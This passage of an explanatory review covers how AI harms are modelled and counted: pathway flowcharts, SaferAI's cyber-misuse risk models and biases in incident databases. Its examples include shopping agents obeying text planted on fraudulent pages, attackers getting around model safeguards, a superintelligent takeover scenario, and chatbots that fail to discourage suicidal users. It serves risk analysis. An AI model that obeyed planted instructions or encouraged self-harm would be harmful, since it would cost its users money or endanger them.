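| Polarity | Is one agent involved, or several that interact? | One | Several |
| Linearity | Is it a straight chain, or are there feedback loops? | Straight chain | Feedback loops |
| Reach | Who suffers, those involved or outsiders? | Those involved | Those involved |
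| Order | Is it a direct effect or a knock-on effect? | Direct | Varies |

Each answer suggests general precautions. If the harm is intentional, companies can check who their customers are. If it involves feedback loops, Chin recommends methods such as STPA. The labels are rough, though. Chin's detailed entry for gradual loss of control lists both competency and order as "variable", but the paper's summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order".

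Chin then draws a flowchart for one scenario of each kind. In words, the chart for gradual loss of control is roughly:

AI becomes good at many tasks → its use spreads → people lose paid work → they cannot afford basic needs → they lose control over their lives

The chart helps show where people could intervene. Few people would want to block the first step, because capable AI is useful, so Chin looks for measures further along, such as managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. In the chart for a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, nearly all the measures come at the start, for example halting development as systems approach dangerous levels of automated research. For data centre emissions, measures are possible at both ends, from more efficient training to carbon removal.

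Chin assigns no probabilities, so readers have to judge how likely each causal link is. The historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when a large sell order and high-frequency trading algorithms briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the US stock market. The crash shows that automation introduced over years can cause a sudden failure, but it doesn't help much in judging whether AI will leave people without work, or whether people without work would be unable to meet their basic needs.

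### When safeguards fail together

A modeller who does want numbers has to decide how the steps are related. The following figures are invented. Suppose that shopping agents visit 10,000 pages with planted text. The agent obeys on 5% of them, the filter misses 20% of the resulting payments, and customers approve half of those that get through:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 50 losses

Multiplying the averages like this assumes that a page that fools the agent is no more likely than any other to fool the filter. But a skilled fraudster might have made one page in ten, each imitating a real checkout page and requesting an ordinary-looking payment. On these 1,000 pages, the agent obeys 30% of the time and the filter would miss 80% of payments. The rates on the other 9,000 pages must then be about 2.2% and 13.3% to keep the overall averages at 5% and 20%.

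| | Skilled pages | Other pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent obeys | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Filter misses | 240 | 26.7 | 266.7 |
| Customer approves | 120 | 13.3 | 133.3 |

Losses rise from 50 to about 133, although neither safeguard has become worse on average. A company that tested the filter on sample payments from all 10,000 pages would still find that it missed 20%. In use, however, the filter checks only the 500 payments that the agent has prepared. It misses 53% of these because 300 of them come from skilled pages. Raising the filter's miss rate from 20% to 53% in the first calculation would cause the same losses, so dependence between safeguards can matter as much as their average strength.

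Dependence can also reduce losses. If the filter caught every payment from the skilled pages and missed 22% of the rest, it would still miss 20% on average, but losses would fall to about 22.

Leveson and Thomas describe a case involving lithium-ion aircraft batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery malfunction also cut power to the aircraft's smoke-removal system, so this safeguard was least likely to work when the crew needed it. The *Fault Tree Handbook* had warned analysts about this kind of problem in 1981. It advises that if one failure changes the conditions for the next, the analyst should label the second event "B given A" and analyse it under those conditions.

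Most AI risk models are still built on the assumption that their estimates are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that modelling the connections takes a lot of work, because five estimates form 10 pairs and ten form 45. The payment example suggests an approach that takes less work: look for one shared cause, such as the fraudster's skill, and split the cases by that.

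### Acting before the first disaster

The main argument for pathway models is that they can be built before anyone is hurt. For a harm such as an engineered pandemic, the first entry in an incident database would come too late. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that regulators who wait for observed harm miss risks that are new or emerge only at scale.

History supports this argument only in part. An early warning gives an organisation time to act, but the organisation may not use that time, or may stop looking for warnings. The 1975 reactor study anticipated the main ingredients of the Three Mile Island accident, but according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began using probabilistic risk assessment only after the accident. NASA once calculated an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and the result discouraged it from making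 more such calculations until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Pathway models also make assumptions explicit. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI companies mostly measure what their AI models can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show who would use the model, what they would target, or what defences they would face. Someone who draws the whole pathway has to fill in these details or leave a visible gap. Jackson and colleagues think this makes the exercise worthwhile even before anyone adds numbers. In the payment example, a critic can ask why the modeller multiplied the averages in the first calculation and suggest a test that would settle the question.

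A model can also show where effort would do the most good. In the second version of the example, skilled pages account for 90% of the losses. Halving the filter's miss rate on those pages would prevent 60 losses, while halving it on all the others would prevent fewer than seven. News reports of the 133 losses would be unlikely to show this. The calculation depends on the invented split between skilled and ordinary pages, and a real company would have to measure that split before spending money based on the result.

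Comparisons between measures can be correct even when the estimated totals are far off. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same one of three measures as most helpful. That may be enough for someone choosing between the three.

### Pathways that nobody listed

Critics object that a general-purpose system can fail in ways no one thought to map, because its tasks are open-ended and it can find new ways to carry them out. Wisakanto and colleagues, who favour modelling, compare the problem to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They say that no one can list every way AI could cause harm, and Chin says much the same about the flowcharts.

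Experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper concluded that many current models may provide only a lower bound on risk. The listed pathways may cover only part of the danger, and no one has an objective test for when the list is long enough. But a model that leaves out pathways can still overestimate the total if its estimates for the listed ones are too high. In the payment example, multiplying the averages gives 50 losses, but the true figure would be 22 if the filter were good at catching skilled fraud.

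The modellers reply that an incomplete model is still useful for some decisions. Jackson and colleagues think it can be used to identify the most important known pathways and compare ways of blocking them. They think it is much less suited to certifying that a system is safe or that its risk is below a limit, since both require an upper bound on the risk. Wisakanto and colleagues add that working through a broad set of categories uncovers pathways that a list of familiar worries would miss. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they deliberately give up some detail for this breadth.

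This reply is convincing when the choice is between two similar measures, such as two versions of the filter. It is weaker when one measure would also block pathways missing from the model. Suppose the bank could hold every payment to a new recipient for a day, long enough for customers to spot and cancel a fraud. The delay would protect them against both planted text and a thief with a stolen password. A modeller who had left out password theft would underestimate the delay's value and might choose a better filter instead. Incomplete models therefore tend to bias the choice towards narrow fixes. A modeller can partly correct for this by giving extra weight to safeguards close to the harm, because money leaving the account has to pass through the bank even on pathways the model omits.

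## The case for combining both in a numerical risk model

The payment example used invented numbers, but a modeller can find real ones for some links that existed long before AI. Criminals have broken into companies for decades, for example, and police forces, insurers and security firms have counted many of the attacks. Other links depend on what an AI system adds, and there is little record of that yet. The argument for a combined model is that past incidents should set the starting point and experts should estimate what the record lacks.

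SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models of this kind in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs.

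### From a capability to a yearly loss

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The example lists in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, so the modellers keep those that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the stages of an attack and the damage from a successful one.
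3. Estimate a baseline for each of these, assuming that attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. SaferAI used scores on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Estimate the uplift, meaning how much each value changes when attackers have an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a range for the yearly loss.

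The formula behind all nine models is:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack has several stages and the attacker must get through all of them:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

SaferAI based the stages on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving from one machine to another.

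An invented case shows how the factors work together:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Yearly loss | $10 million | about $28.5 million | 2.85 |

The loss nearly triples, although no single factor doubles. The probability of success rises more than the other factors, but that rise can also come from small gains at each stage of an attack. If an attack has five stages and the attacker gets through each one 63% of the time, about 10% of attacks succeed. If the success rate at each stage rises to 71%, about 18% of attacks succeed. Someone who tested only whether AI makes attacks more successful would predict a loss of $18 million and miss the increase from the other factors.

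Murray and colleagues calculate how much each factor contributes to such an increase by taking the logarithm of each ratio. In the invented case, the higher probability of success accounts for about 56% of the increase, the extra attackers and extra attempts for 17% each, and the greater damage for 9%.

### A baseline from ordinary crime

One of the nine scenarios is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of such gangs by narrowing down a larger group:

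700 ransomware affiliates → 200 gangs of about ten → 80 that target companies of this size → 32 that both steal and encrypt data → about 10 that break in this way

An affiliate is a criminal or gang that rents ransomware from a larger operation. LockBit, once the largest of these operations, had 193 affiliates at its height, and the total of 700 is an extrapolation from that number. Some of the later fractions come from surveys of victims and others are assumptions.

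The other values are 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage, most of it the cost of recovery:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The estimate of 200 attempts is a compromise between three others: 150 from how much work ten people can do, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a gang needs a payout to stay together. To get 350, Murray and colleagues assumed that each gang succeeds about 35 times a year and that 10% of attempts succeed. But in the finished model, the probabilities of success at each stage multiply to 6.4%. At that rate, 35 successes would take about 550 attempts, which is above the upper limit of 500 they set. With 550 attempts, the baseline loss would be $280 million.

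The same records also allow a much lower baseline, of about $25 million to $50 million. Some of them count three to six successes a year per affiliate, and elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole gang. Murray and colleagues attributed that many successes to each of the gang's ten members, but the lower baseline follows if the count is for the whole gang.

Comparing the estimates with recorded ransom payments, a simple form of back-testing, supports a figure between the high and low readings. Murray and colleagues scaled the gangs' income up to an assumed 3,000 ransomware criminals worldwide and got about $600 million, compared with $813 million in recorded payments for 2024. The high reading would imply about $1.7 billion and the low one less than $300 million. So the baseline of $102 million is plausible, but incident records alone were not enough to establish it.

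None of this came from an AI incident database either. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust statistics, so they start from ordinary crime. This works for ransomware, which was common before criminals had useful AI. It works less well for an attack that nobody has tried, because the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. An AI system escaping human control has no such baseline, because it could not happen in a world without AI.

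A domain expert reviewed each baseline. The team tested one reviewer by changing three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests the reviewer read carefully, but the test covered only one person and gross errors, so it provides little evidence about whether the other nine probabilities were right.

### Nine experts and a language model

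SaferAI estimated the uplift through expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical estimates from specialists. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

The experts saw descriptions of five tasks from each benchmark, in order of difficulty. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each task, the experts imagined an AI model that could reliably do that task and all the easier ones but usually failed at harder ones. They then estimated ten values, such as the probability that a gang with full use of that model would gain access to a company's network. Each expert had to make 50 estimates across the five levels of difficulty.

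For each estimate, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they were that the true value lay between the two limits. After the first round, they compared their reasoning in an online workshop run by experienced forecasters, then made their final estimates individually.

Experts at the workshop raised causes that a benchmark cannot measure. Some argued that AI would create few new ransomware gangs because the hardest barrier is social. LockBit, for example, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old published code and work alone, and critics replied that victims take threats from well-known gangs more seriously. The experts also disagreed widely about ransom negotiation. An AI model that is good at hacking might be no better than an ordinary one at persuading a company to pay.

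The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, partly because only probabilities are capped at 100%. Some answers also showed signs of inattention or fatigue. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken far more of the experts' time, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. They prompted it to answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both had estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound, so the human experts'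 estimates of the total increase in risk were much higher, in places more than ten times the language model's.

The language model and the experts agree on probabilities but disagree on the three quantities in the formula, so it is risky to treat their agreement as a sign that the model can replace the experts. The comparison does not show who is right, because nobody knows the true uplift. The nine experts were also recruited for convenience, and in such a small group the averages may depend heavily on one or two people.

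### What the nine models showed

For the simulation, SaferAI represented each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it and probabilities attached. In the ransomware network, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the number of gangs, their attempts, the stages of an attack and the damage. The simulation draws a value for each factor, calculates the loss and repeats this many times. Each time, it takes all the values from one randomly chosen expert, so if an expert expects both more attackers and more damage, both estimates enter the same loss calculation.

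In seven of the nine scenarios, AI raised the average expected loss above the baseline. The largest increase was for amateur phishing, where AI can write personalised emails and gather information about targets. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor drove the increase in every scenario. Murray and colleagues also paired two ransomware scenarios to see whether AI would let gangs move on to larger companies, and found no clear sign that it would.

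The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a top state agency. In its written reasons, the language model suggested that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from how the language model expressed uncertainty. The simulation calculates the average of many quantities with this formula:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

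Suppose the baseline for recovery costs runs from $0.3 million to $1.5 million, with $0.65 million as the most likely value. The average is about $0.73 million, above the most likely value because the range extends further above it than below. If an estimator keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $0.8 million, the average falls to $0.65 million. The expected damage drops by 11%, although the estimator never claimed that AI makes attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often narrowed ranges in this way, so the two exceptions are weak evidence that AI was reducing those risks.

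All these results assume the AI capabilities of October 2025. The benchmark scores came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and an OpenAI coding agent that found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. The second score was already out of date, because newer AI models had not been added to the public results. The rule for converting it was also crude, because it treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although the agent had solved tasks that ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty.

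AI models are now far better at hacking than either of these systems, so the results for seven of the nine scenarios are out of date. SaferAI also ran its risk models for an AI that could do even the hardest of the chosen tasks. This "saturated" setting produced significantly higher estimated losses and is probably a better guide to the end of 2026. Linking risk to benchmark scores makes updates easy, since a modeller can enter a new score without consulting the experts again. But this only works until AI models reach the top of the benchmark. After that, a more capable model gets the same score and the same estimated loss, so the modeller needs harder tasks and new expert estimates.

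### Updating an estimate with incidents

Touzet and colleagues argue that modellers should keep revising their estimates as new test results and incidents come in. To revise a probability, a modeller might start with a Beta(2, 18) distribution, which roughly represents the belief of someone who has seen two attacks succeed and 18 fail. Its mean is 2 / (2 + 18), or 0.10, the same as the baseline in the invented case. The modeller then adds the number of new successes to the 2 and the number of new failures to the 18.

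Suppose the next 20 reported attacks include six successes:

Beta(2 + 6, 18 + 14) = Beta(8, 32), with mean 0.20

The estimated probability has doubled, and so has the baseline loss, from $10 million to $20 million. But failed attacks often go unnoticed or unreported. If a success is three times as likely as a failure to be reported, the modeller should give each reported success a third of the weight. The six successes then count as two:

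Beta(2 + 2, 18 + 14) = Beta(4, 32), with mean 0.11

The loss is now about $11 million. The modeller could instead count each reported failure as three, which gives 0.12. The two corrections give slightly different results because the second treats the reports as more evidence, but both remove most of the apparent increase.

Collecting more reports would not fix this bias. With 600 successes in 2,000 reports and the same threefold bias, the uncorrected estimate would be almost 0.30, although the true rate would be 0.125. The modeller would also be much more confident in the wrong answer. Incident data therefore improve a causal model only if someone also models how incidents get reported, and the threefold figure needs evidence too.

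An investigator can also use a network to reason backwards from an incident to its likely cause. Suppose that attackers use AI in 20% of attacks, and that 18% of those attacks succeed, compared with 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 attacks, 36 succeed with AI and 80 without it. If the investigator knows only that an attack succeeded, the chance that the attacker used AI is 36 in 116, or 31%. SaferAI's networks are too simple for some calculations of this kind. Murray and colleagues note, for example, that the networks cannot show how likely one stage was to succeed given success at another.

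### Working back from a threshold

SaferAI's method starts with a capability and estimates the loss. A government might instead want to decide how much risk is acceptable, then ask what would keep an AI system within that limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration already sets such limits for aircraft, requiring failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

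Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with a second proposal, which uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, so the two approaches differ mainly in what the network is for. Jackson and colleagues credit such networks with being able to show which events depend on others and to take in new evidence from tests and incidents. But the networks quickly become large. An event with five possible causes, each either present or absent, has 32 combinations of causes, and an expert may have to supply a probability for each. Experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated numbers even for simpler questions.

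To work backwards in the invented case, suppose a government limits losses from this type of attack to $20 million a year. With 120 attackers, six attempts each and $220,000 in damage per success, losses stay below the limit only if fewer than about 12.6% of attacks succeed. AI has raised the success rate from 10% to 18%, so safeguards would have to remove about two-thirds of that increase, or else reduce the number of attempts or the damage per success.

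The arithmetic provides no basis for choosing the $20 million limit. Murray and colleagues suggest starting from a limit for a whole category of risk and working out what it implies for each scenario. That requires knowing how much of the category each scenario represents, and nine narrow scenarios cover only part of cybercrime.

### Objections to the numbers

Critics worry that a figure such as $102 million looks like a measurement when it is mostly a chain of guesses. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, aided by the AI of October 2025, the language model's estimates gave a 90% range for yearly losses of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold difference. Some links between the benchmarks and real attacks are also very weak. SaferAI had no suitable test of negotiation, so it estimated success in ransom negotiations partly from scores on hacking puzzles. Murray and colleagues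 acknowledge that the size of ransoms probably has little to do with either benchmark.

They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures but defend the figures as a way to find out where people disagree. If one expert calls the uplift "significant" and another calls it "limited", they may both mean a 30% increase. With numbers, they can see whether they disagree about the gangs, the attempts or the damage. Nobody could have found the conflict between the 10% and 6.4% success rates, for example, in a purely verbal account. A prediction that losses will rise tenfold is also easier to prove wrong than a prediction that they will rise significantly.

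This defence is a better reason to publish the workings than to publish the total. A busy official is likely to remember the $102 million and forget the range. A wide range can also mislead, because SaferAI asked for uncertainty about average losses, so even the upper figure does not describe the worst possible year. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risk where a few rare disasters cause much of the damage, and recommend modelling those separately.

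A second objection is that a numerical model can wrongly treat its factors as independent. SaferAI avoids the worst form of this problem by asking for the probability of each stage given success at the one before. Its benchmark scores also act as a shared cause, since a more capable AI model can raise several factors at once. But the networks don't directly link the probability of success to the number of attackers, although more criminals would probably try an attack that works more often.

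The effect of leaving out that link depends on how strong the link is. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one in which 100 attackers succeed 10% of the time and another in which 140 succeed 26% of the time. The averages are 120 attackers and 18%, as in the invented case, and multiplying them gives a loss of $28.5 million. Calculating the loss in each future separately and then averaging gives $30.6 million. The 7% difference is small compared with the other uncertainties here, though it would grow if success attracted many more attackers.

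The assumption that defenders do nothing new is harder to justify. SaferAI modelled in detail how attackers might use AI but left out new or improved defences because it judged that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. Murray and colleagues say their method could be extended to include defenders. If better filters and faster repairs held the probability of success in the invented case to 13%, the loss would be about $21 million instead of $28.5 million. But attackers might respond by making more attempts or choosing weaker targets, so a modeller could not adjust only the probability of success.

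SaferAI also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model's abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a modified open model. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. It should apply only to the increase in loss from AI, because criminals who fail to get past the safeguards can still attack in the old way. If half of the attackers in the invented case got access, the expected loss would be about $19 million, halfway between the totals with and without AI. Multiplying the full $28.5 million by half would give about $14 million and make the safeguards look much more effective than they were.

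## Whether incident counts show how common a harm is

SaferAI's modellers started from ordinary crime because they thought reports of AI incidents were too scarce for reliable statistics, but these reports are becoming more common. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), the AI Incident Database's count rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Atherton, who edits the database, attributes part of this growth to closer media scrutiny, and the growing use of AI could explain another part, so the growth may not show how quickly AI is becoming more harmful.

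### Three quantities in one count

The number of incidents in a database depends on exposure (how many occasions there were for the harm to occur), the harm rate (harms divided by exposure) and the reporting probability (the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in the database):

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that raw counts mix these three. One of the co-authors, McGregor, founded the AI Incident Database, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

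Some invented numbers for shopping agents show the problem. In the first year, the database records 10 losses. In the second it records 20, and there are at least three ways that could happen:

| | Purchases | Losses per 10,000 purchases | Losses | Chance of being recorded | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Second year, if more people use agents | 4 million | 5 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
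| Second year, if journalists pay more attention | 1 million | 5 | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Second year, if agents get worse | 1 million | 20 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |

The count doubles in all three cases, but a purchase becomes safer in two of them. Someone who sees only the counts of 10 and 20 cannot tell which case it is.

The formula also assumes one record for each harm, but a single record can cover many harms, as with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Booth cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in December 2025. An editor could file all of them as one incident.

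### How a harm gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. For the laptop payment, they would be:

| Filter | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Detection | The customer notices that the money has gone |
| Attribution | The customer or the bank realises that an AI agent was involved |
| Recording | Someone writes down what happened and keeps the record |
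| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it, such as a journalist |
| Capture | A volunteer or the database's software finds the report |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition of an incident |

If each of the six filters lets through half of the losses that reach it, only one in 64 gets into the database. If each lets through 90%, about 53% do. Because these chances multiply, a type of harm that is somewhat more likely to pass each filter can end up with dozens of times as many records as an equally common type.

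The harms most likely to be recorded in an incident database are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite a chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media and a fatal crash involving a driverless car. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach court have a moderate chance of being recorded. The harm least likely to be recorded is the kind caused by a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone notices the pattern.

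Studies of news coverage support this, although they measure what journalists write about and not what they miss. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find negative effects of AI in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious actors appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 31.1% of the American ones.

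Coverage also varied with an outlet's political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1% of articles from right-wing American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones, and the two groups often focused on different victims. Right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour. A database that drew on only one group would therefore contain a different mix of incidents.

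Some of the gaps between countries could reflect real differences in harm. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, and many of the rest were behind paywalls. Harm from people's own interactions with AI, such as relying on it too much or using it unsafely, was the least covered category in the sample, at 9.3% of articles, which is relevant to the chatbot case below.

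Incident counts can depend as much on how a database sorts its records as on what journalists cover. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examines harms to workers in two collections. The OECD's monitor listed 600 incidents affecting workers in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024. The AI Incident Database had no label for workers, so Ledford searched all 721 of its incidents by keyword, read the matches and found 57. The monitor had labelled 35% of its 600 as future threats, whereas Ledford left speculative harms out of the 57. The monitor's label for workers also covered people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure at work. Neither number is a good measure of how many workers AI has harmed. Ledford also suspects that entertainment is over-represented, because events such as the Hollywood strikes attracted heavy coverage that had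 little to do with how exposed the industry's workers were.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, advise against using the number of articles attached to each incident to correct for media attention. They examined 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. These had 4,743 reports in total, an average of about five each, with a range of 1 to 58. Often a single prolific submitter had added most of an incident's reports. One such submitter described stopping the search for more articles when new ones added nothing interesting, or when time ran out. A high count may therefore reflect how much time a volunteer had. The database also had seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and Richards and colleagues think this focus may exist because a few editors submitted many of the reports.

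### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three quantities for one serious harm. They asked how many US conversations a year involved a user seeking support from an AI system that then encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The exposure is the number of conversations in which users sought such support. The harm is a poor response, whether or not the user was later injured.

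Nobody publishes these totals, so they built them from partial figures:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024. About 18% were in the United States, and ChatGPT had about 75% of the traffic to the main AI platforms. That gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million weekly users of all such systems in the country. By December 2025, the same method gives about 243 million.
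2. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For January 2024, this means about 51,000 conversations a week.
3. OpenAI had also published test results for several of its models. From these, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT responded poorly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October.

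They assumed that other companies' chatbots and users were like OpenAI's, filled in missing months by drawing straight lines between known ones, and added up each year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Poor responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Harms counted in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | × 5,000 to 55,000 |

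By these estimates, a conversation in 2025 was a little over half as likely to go badly as one in 2024. But there were so many more conversations that the number of poor responses still grew by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating", which readers could take to mean that the total fell.

The database's count, by contrast, rose several thousandfold from 2024 to 2025, mostly because two organisations had published statistics. A language model searched the records for matches and estimated how many harms each one described. It found two records in 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 in 2025. Of those 12, six were about individuals, three were about safety tests in which chatbots had given bad answers, and three summarised a wider problem. Two of the summaries account for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of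 its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms including self-harm.

The OECD's monitor had a similar problem. Its matches rose from eight to 77, but after removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues counted one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. The monitor's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a lawsuit or a follow-up story weeks later as a new incident.

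Very little of this harm reaches the databases. Two records out of 2.4 million poor responses is less than one in a million. That is unsurprising, since hardly anyone reports a bad conversation unless it ends in injury. Mengesha and colleagues treat the database counts only as a minimum, and even the highest count for 2025 is under 3% of their estimate of the true number.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

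The assumptions do not all matter equally. If 0.3% of users had such conversations instead of 0.15%, the number of conversations and the number of poor responses would both double, so the rate of poor responses would stay the same. The 0.15% figure therefore affects the estimated size of the problem but has almost no effect on estimates of whether chatbots became safer.

OpenAI's test results matter much more, because the estimate keeps the share of poor responses at 60% until July 2025. All of the improvement therefore comes from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, and its October update. OpenAI ran the tests on conversations it described as challenging, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. It reported some results only as graphs or relative changes, and it benefits from showing progress.

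Other companies may not have improved as much. Google, for example, had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Suppose that a third of the 2025 conversations took place on other platforms, which still responded poorly 60% of the time. There would then be about 5.1 million poor responses instead of 4 million, a rate of 42%. That is still lower than in 2024, but the improvement is much smaller.

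An average can also hide an increase in harm within one group. Most of the widely reported deaths involve teenagers, and many teenagers use companion chatbots, which tend to agree with and validate their users. Character.AI, the largest of these platforms, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. The risk to its users could have risen while the national average fell. Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying teenagers and companion platforms separately.

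A simulation represented the uncertainty in the totals by drawing random values within assumed margins of error, a factor of two for each harm total and a factor of 1.5 for each exposure total. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "escalating", where exposure and the harm rate both rise, 9.8%.

The 58.6% understates how strongly the inputs favour a falling harm rate, and it is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. With these margins, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the second figure from the first, splits the resulting 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating", and counts the rest as unclassifiable. But the margins are themselves rough guesses, and random draws cannot reveal a systematic error, such as a test that overstates the safety of newer models.

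### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a much easier case because US operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and some publish how far their cars have driven. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles even though the count nearly doubled.

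Even these figures involve some guesswork. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the industry's 2025 mileage from that of Waymo, which runs the largest US fleet. Waymo had 49% of the miles in one source and 68% of the crash reports in another, so they scaled up its mileage using each share and averaged the results. The lower share alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles and the higher one about 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

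The reporting rules also differed slightly between the two years, because an amendment to the federal reporting order took effect after 16 June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). But for the crash rate to have stayed at 9.4, the amendment would have had to keep about 740 crashes out of the 2025 record. That is more than 40% of the year's crashes, and the amendment applied for only half of the year.

Because human drivers also crash, and their miles are known too, researchers can ask whether the technology is safer than what it replaces. These are the latest comparisons, in crashes per million miles:

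| Analysis | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crashes with any injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, crashes with serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
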